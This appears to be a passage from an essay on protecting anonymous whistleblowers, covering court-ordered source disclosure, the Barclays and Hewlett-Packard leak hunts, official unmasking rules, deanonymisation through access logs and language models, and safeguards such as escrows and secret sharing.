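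If the tester's company does not believe the reporter, he should tell her what has happened, because she can end the injustice and has a strong duty to try, perhaps through a lawyer. If she refuses, he could testify for her colleague without naming her. Exposing her would usually just get her fired instead of her colleague, and neither of them did anything wrong. If the colleague faced prison and nothing else could clear him, the reporter would have a much better reason to break his promise.

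A court can order a reporter to name an anonymous source. The US Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that reporters have no constitutional right to withhold a source's name from a grand jury. Most states give reporters some protection, but it has gaps. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees who are thinking of speaking out, warns that anonymity is never guaranteed. It cites Matthew Cooper, a *Time* reporter who testified in the Plame case at the last minute, after a judge had ordered him to jail. Other witnesses have less protection than reporters, as Ilya Sutskever found when lawyers asked him who had supplied his screenshots.

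A court order is a better reason to identify a source than the reporter's own opinion, because a judge has heard arguments from both sides. But judges can be wrong. In 1989 Tetra, a British company, wanted to know who had leaked its financial plans to William Goodwin, a trainee journalist. The courts ordered Goodwin to reveal the name and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. It found that an injunction had already stopped the press from publishing the plans, and that the company's remaining wish to find a disloyal employee did not outweigh the protection of sources.

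The reporter should therefore appeal first, and ask the judge whether the company could get what it needs from other evidence. If he loses, he can ask to give the name under seal, so that only the court and the lawyers see it. Whether he should go to jail rather than comply depends largely on what he promised. If he told the tester he would obey a final court order, she accepted the risk of being named. If he told her he would never name her, she may have handed over the logs because she believed him.

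## Procedures that stop one person from unmasking a source

Consent, a court order or a proven lie may justify naming a source, but somebody has to judge whether one of these applies. At Hewlett-Packard in 2006 and Barclays in 2016, the people who made that judgement had a stake in the answer. The colleagues who might have stopped them either didn't know what they were doing or were helping them.

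### Two searches that went wrong

Barclays already had a sensible rule when its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank supervisor, staff could try to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the bank's whistleblowing team found the allegations false and malicious. In practice, the Compliance department decided.

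The letter, from a "John Q. Public" who claimed to be a shareholder, criticised the hiring of a senior executive and how Staley had handled earlier concerns about the man at another employer. Staley thought the author was a former colleague from outside the bank, whom the policy didn't protect. On 28 June 2016 he asked the security team to identify the author. The next day the bank's heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources advised him not to pursue this, and the whistleblowing team told security to stop.

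On 8 July Compliance told Staley that the complaints about the hiring process seemed unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told security that he had clearance, and the search resumed. Security learned when and where the sender had bought the postage, and tried to get video footage of the purchase.

A phone call could have prevented this. Less than two weeks earlier, security staff had heard that tracing the author was unacceptable, but they took the chief executive's word that it was now acceptable. If they had needed written approval from Compliance, they would have learned that he didn't have it.

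Staley had not tried to identify who wrote a second letter, because its authors claimed to be employees. But the two letters made similar allegations, so finding out who wrote one might have exposed whoever wrote the other.

In addition to Staley's British fine, Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus, according to WealthBriefing. Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) reports that New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. British regulators did not fine the bank, but the Bank of England announced that, until the end of 2020, Barclays would have to report every year on any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

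In January 2006, Hewlett-Packard began searching for an unnamed source whom the news site CNET had quoted about a management retreat. Patricia Dunn, who chaired the board, suspected a director and ordered a private investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP obtained reporters' phone records to find sources*. The investigators obtained phone records by pretending to be other people.

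Kevin Hunsaker, a Hewlett-Packard lawyer and ethics officer, raised concerns on 30 January about whether the methods were legal. Four days later he told the outside investigator which two directors he suspected and asked for personal phone records, according to a company document described in Redmond Channel Partner's *House Panel Subpoenas 3 in HP Scandal* (2006). The investigator was in a poor position to refuse because his firm had worked almost exclusively for Hewlett-Packard for eight years (SecurityInfoWatch, *Lawmakers Press HP on Corporate Spying Scandal*).

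In May, Dunn named George Keyworth as the source in front of the whole board, and the board voted to ask him to resign. Another director, Thomas Perkins, resigned in protest. Keyworth later admitted that he had spoken to CNET, so the investigators had identified the right person. But *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (Gordon, 2006) reports that Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives lost their positions because of the scandal. California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three hired investigators with felonies, although the charges against Dunn and several others were dropped in 2007.

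Hewlett-Packard needed someone outside the investigation who could stop it. Hunsaker had the right doubts, but he was helping to run the investigation, and an ethics officer who is trying to identify a culprit can't also be the check on the methods used. The company hired outside lawyers to examine the methods only after Perkins had resigned and asked for an inquiry.

### Rules that governments already use

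Article 16 of the European Union's whistleblower directive covers people who receive a report through an official channel. The text appears in the European Union's *Provisions Applicable to Internal and External Reporting*. Suppose the tester who found the false 2% figure works in Paris and has reported it to a French authority. The programmer who wrote the scoring program now wants to know who accused him. The authority would have to work through these steps:

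1. It asks whether she explicitly consents. If she does, it can tell him.
2. If she refuses, it asks whether EU or national law obliges it to reveal her name in an official investigation or a court case. A legal duty to protect the programmer's right to defend himself could qualify.
3. It asks whether naming her is necessary and proportionate. Here it probably isn't, because the programmer can answer the charge by looking at the logs.
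4. If it still has to name her, it tells her first and sends her its reasons in writing, unless a warning would jeopardise the investigation or the case.

The same steps apply to anything that would let him deduce her name, such as the fact that the report came from one of six people. But the article deals with people who already know who she is, and does not expressly forbid her employer to work out her identity from other evidence.

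American inspectors general are the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an inspector general who receives a complaint from an agency's employee may not reveal her identity without her consent, unless he determines that this is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". Unlike Staley, he usually has no stake in the complaint, but he does have an interest in finishing his investigation, and he alone decides what is unavoidable. PEER's *Inspector Generals*, a guide from a group that supports public employees, warns that nobody may be able to review his decision and that the employee may have no remedy.

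The most detailed procedure comes from American intelligence agencies. When an agency circulates a report that mentions an American, it usually replaces the name with a phrase such as "U.S. person 1". An official who wants the name has to ask for it to be "unmasked". The Americans mentioned are not sources, but the problem is similar, because an official could ask for a name to hurt a political rival.

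ODNI's *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*, issued by the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, sets minimum requirements for these requests. The agency must record who is asking, which report contains the name, who will receive it, and the facts showing why each recipient needs it for their job. Only the agency's head, or someone the head has authorised in writing, can approve the request. If the information came from another agency, that agency must agree too. The agency must keep the records, including who approved or refused the request, for at least five years.

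In an emergency, an approver can release the name based on a spoken explanation, but a written justification must follow within five business days. The rules are stricter between a presidential election and the inauguration, when an outgoing government might want to spy on the incoming one. If the masked person belongs to the new president's transition team, the agency's top lawyer must also agree, and leaders of the congressional intelligence committees must normally be told within 14 days.

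Agencies publish yearly totals of the identities they unmask. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) records that, at other agencies' request, the National Security Agency unmasked 24,487 identities in 2025 in reports based on one surveillance programme, up from 12,873 in 2024. A single report about foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure caused the increase. Outsiders can see from the totals that something has changed, but not whether each request was justified.

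These rules and the two corporate failures suggest six parts of a good procedure. The table shows which parts each rule contains.

| Part | Article 16 | Inspectors general | Intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | A legal duty in an investigation or court case | Naming her is unavoidable | Facts showing why each recipient needs the name |
| Decision-maker with no stake | Not specified | Usually | Not guaranteed |
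| Second approver | No | No | Yes, if another agency supplied the information |
| Notice and a chance to object | Notice, but no stated right to object | Neither | Neither |
| Record of the decision | Written reasons, when the person receives notice | Not required by the section | Yes, for five years |
| Penalty for going around the process | Yes, under another article of the directive | Not in the section | Not in the guidance |

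None of the three gives the source a stated right to object before being identified, a right the *Dendrite* test gives anonymous writers. An objection is useful because the source may know something the decision-maker doesn't. For example, the tester might point out that the manager asking for her name approved the 2% figure.

A second approver is useful only if they can refuse. Several people took part in Hewlett-Packard's search for a leaker, but they worked for the company or depended on it for business.

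### How sources are identified without a broken promise

A confidential source can lose her anonymity even if everyone who knows her name keeps quiet, because most office software records who opened each file and when. Suppose a newspaper publishes three internal documents from a company with 2,000 employees, and 100 employees had opened each one. If people opened files independently, an innocent employee would have a 5% chance of having opened any one document and a 0.0125% chance of having opened all three. There would be only about a 22% chance that any innocent employee had opened all three, so the company could be fairly confident that anyone who had was the source. In practice colleagues open the same files, so more innocent employees would probably have opened all three.

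Investigators identified the American contractor Reality Winner in 2017 after she sent a news site a secret report on Russian interference in elections. They found that six people had printed the report, searched those people's work computers, and found that only Winner had emailed the site.

Writing style can also identify a source. For decades, researchers have identified authors by habits such as how often they use common words, where they put commas and how long their sentences are. Language models have made this much easier. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, 125 words she had never published. It named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different writer. Piper is a journalist with a great deal of published work, though, and Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly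 difficult* (2026) reports that Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

An employer doesn't need published work, because it has years of its employees' emails and messages to compare.

### What the 2026 study found

The best evidence on using language models to identify anonymous writers comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, the AI safety research programme MATS, and Anthropic. Its methods rely mainly on what people say about themselves, such as their job, city and hobbies, rather than on how they write.

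The first experiment covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

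The researchers also tried the agent on real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named the wrong person for two and gave no answer for the other 22. These figures are less certain, because the researchers had to judge whether each match was right.

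For larger tests they built a system that works in four steps:

1. A model reads someone's posts and extracts the details that might identify them.
2. The system converts these details into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose numbers are most similar.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and chooses one, or none.
4. The system estimates how confident it is, and answers only above a chosen level.

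The researchers used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence level so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

The results were much weaker when people revealed less. In a test on Reddit film fans, the system could use only their opinions about films. At the same 99% accuracy, it matched 2.8% of them across different discussion groups. At 90% accuracy, it matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

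Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to LinkedIn probably care less about privacy than most, so the system would likely identify a smaller share of careful users. They expect its rate of wrong answers to be similar in other cases. A whistleblower may also write only a few paragraphs, whereas some of these users had written hundreds of comments. But her employer may have to choose among only six people rather than 89,000.

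The study also gives a formula that matters for anyone who might be wrongly accused. Let π be the chance that the real author is among the candidates. If she is, the system names her with probability T and names someone else with probability M. If she isn't, it still names somebody with probability F. The share of its accusations that are correct is then:

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose that T is 45%, M is 0.5% and F is 5%. If a company is certain that the source is one of its employees (π = 1), about 99% of the system's accusations will be correct. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the source works there (π = 0.1), because the leak could have come from a contractor, an investor or a hacker, the share falls to about 50%. A manager who still relies on the 99% figure could then dismiss an innocent person about half the time.

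### AI companies and their own leaks

AI companies could easily build such tools, and OpenAI reportedly has. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 report in *The Information*. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and employees' emails. The system finds files or conversations that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

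The report relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. No AI company appears to have confirmed publicly that it has used AI to identify a leaker. The system described in the report is still plausible, because it only automates what investigators already do with access records.

Hewlett-Packard's search took months and involved lawyers and hired investigators, any of whom could have objected. Automation removes this unintended check, because a single security employee with a tool like the one described could produce a list of suspects in minutes without telling anyone else. A company with such a tool should therefore record every search and require a second person's approval before anyone uses it to look for a source.

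Sources can also use language models to disguise their writing. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a model rewrite blog posts and reviews to remove the writers' stylistic habits while keeping the meaning. This reduced a standard score for author identification by 60–70%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that tries to identify a text's author, explains which features revealed the author's identity and suggests safer wording.

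These tools would hide the tester's frequent use of semicolons, but she would still be one of only six suspects. And if she used her employer's chatbot to disguise her message, the company might have a copy of the original.

### Escrows

In an information escrow, a third party holds information and releases it only when an agreed condition is met. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed using escrows for accusations in 2012. An employee could leave a sealed complaint that her manager harassed her, and the escrow would forward it only if somebody else complained about the same manager. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a system like this for students who had experienced sexual assault.

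An escrow could ease the fear of being the only one to speak. Suppose the tester leaves a report about the false figure, to go to the board only once a second person reports the same fault. If each of the other five people with access to the logs independently has a 30% chance of leaving such a report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Two independent reports are also harder to dismiss as one person's grudge.

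But there is a 17% chance that nobody else reports, in which case the 2% figure would stay online while her report remained in escrow. She should be able to set a deadline, after which the escrow system prompts her to decide whether to send the report without a match. Waiting for a match would be a mistake if the danger is urgent.

With a different kind of escrow, the investigator receives the evidence at once and the escrow holds only the tester's identity, in case someone later has a good reason to need it. But whoever runs the escrow can then unmask her without anyone else's agreement.

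### Splitting a secret between several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that any three of them, for example, can recover it together but two can't. The three-person version relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the secret is the number 7. The tester's computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². It then gives each of five keyholders one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Any three keyholders can work out the curve and see where it crosses the axis. The first three, for instance, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two keyholders can't, because whatever number they guess, some parabola crosses the axis there and passes through both of their points.

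Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. The secret is usually a key that unlocks an encrypted file, which here contains the tester's name. If her own computer encrypts the file and creates the shares, nobody at the escrow has to see her name.

Requiring more people to agree makes the system harder to abuse, but also harder to use properly. The table is for five keyholders, each with an assumed 5% chance of being willing to abuse their access and an assumed 80% chance of being available for a legitimate request.

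| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that enough would abuse it | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two | 2.3% | 99% |
| Any three | 0.12% | 94% |
| Any four | 0.003% | 74% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 33% |

Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse access and an 80% chance of being available when needed. If any one of them can open the file, the chance of abuse is 23%. Requiring three of the five lowers it to 0.12%, and legitimate requests still succeed 94% of the time. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but two-thirds of legitimate requests would fail because someone was ill or on holiday.

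These figures assume that the keyholders act independently, which they won't if they share a boss. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the chief executive orders all five to give up their shares and they obey. The chance of abuse under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, and requiring all five to agree would hardly reduce it. Keyholders should therefore have different employers and no reason to fear the same person.

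A court order has an even stronger effect, because honest keyholders will usually obey it. If a judge can order three of them to hand over their shares, splitting the key does not protect the tester. Choosing keyholders in several countries would make such an order harder to enforce, but anyone who promises the tester confidentiality should still tell her that a court might overrule the promise.

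### The tester's company wants her name

Suppose the tester works in California and reports through her company's anonymous channel that the true rate is 18%, and that the chief executive knew this and left the 2% figure online. She has put her name in an escrow with five keyholders. A week later a newspaper publishes the story. The chief executive asks the head of security to find out who was responsible, saying that whoever copied the logs also has 160 answers that give dangerous help with biology.

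His concern may be sincere, but he is one of the accused, and the head of security works for him. A good procedure would go like this:

1. The head of security puts the request in writing. She states the harm she wants to prevent, the evidence for it, and who would receive the name.
2. The request goes to a committee of directors whom the report doesn't accuse. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee the reporting channel, independently of executives and the legal team, so the committee should get its advice from an outside lawyer.
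3. The committee asks whether it can prevent the harm without the name. It could use the channel's anonymous inbox to ask the tester whether she still has the answers and where they are, and tell her how to delete them safely.
4. If that fails, the committee tells her about the request and gives her, say, ten days to object through the inbox or a lawyer. It can shorten this in an emergency.
5. At least three keyholders must then agree. Each records their reasons, and the name goes only to the person who needs it, who should not be an executive.

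The protection depends heavily on who the keyholders are. Suppose two of the five are company directors and the others are a retired judge, a lawyer who helps whistleblowers and an outside technical expert. If the chief executive won over both directors, he would need only one of the three outsiders. With a 5% chance of winning over each outsider, he would have a 14% chance of getting at least one, which is over 100 times the figure in the table. If the rule required four keyholders, he would need two outsiders, and the chance would fall to 0.7%. But a four-of-five rule would also block more legitimate requests, so it would be better to appoint only one director and keep the threshold at three.

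The same approval should apply to any search of access records or emails whose purpose is to find the source. Otherwise the head of security could bypass the escrow and have a short list of suspects within hours. This requirement is the hardest to enforce, because security staff look at access records every day for good reasons, and they can't wait ten days if they think someone is stealing model weights. A reasonable compromise, based on the intelligence agencies' emergency rule, would let one designated person outside the executives' control approve an urgent search at once. Security would have to explain the search in writing within five business days and could not share the results with anyone the report accused.

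The committee's investigation could expose her too. If the committee requested only the biology test logs and interviewed only the people who could open them, the executives would soon know she was one of those people. It could instead request the logs of every safety test from that quarter and ask all the testers the same questions.

The company would also need to penalise people who ignore the procedure. It could dismiss anyone who searched for the source without approval, and refuse to discipline the source based on what they found. A board may hesitate to enforce such a rule against its chief executive, so a regulator could require AI companies to report every attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, as British regulators required of Barclays.

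In this case the request would probably fail at the third step. The tester has good reason to cooperate about the 160 answers. If copies of the answers appeared online and she stopped replying, the committee would have much better grounds for asking the keyholders to act. Even then, they should give her name to the police or an outside investigator who could find the copies, not to the chief executive.
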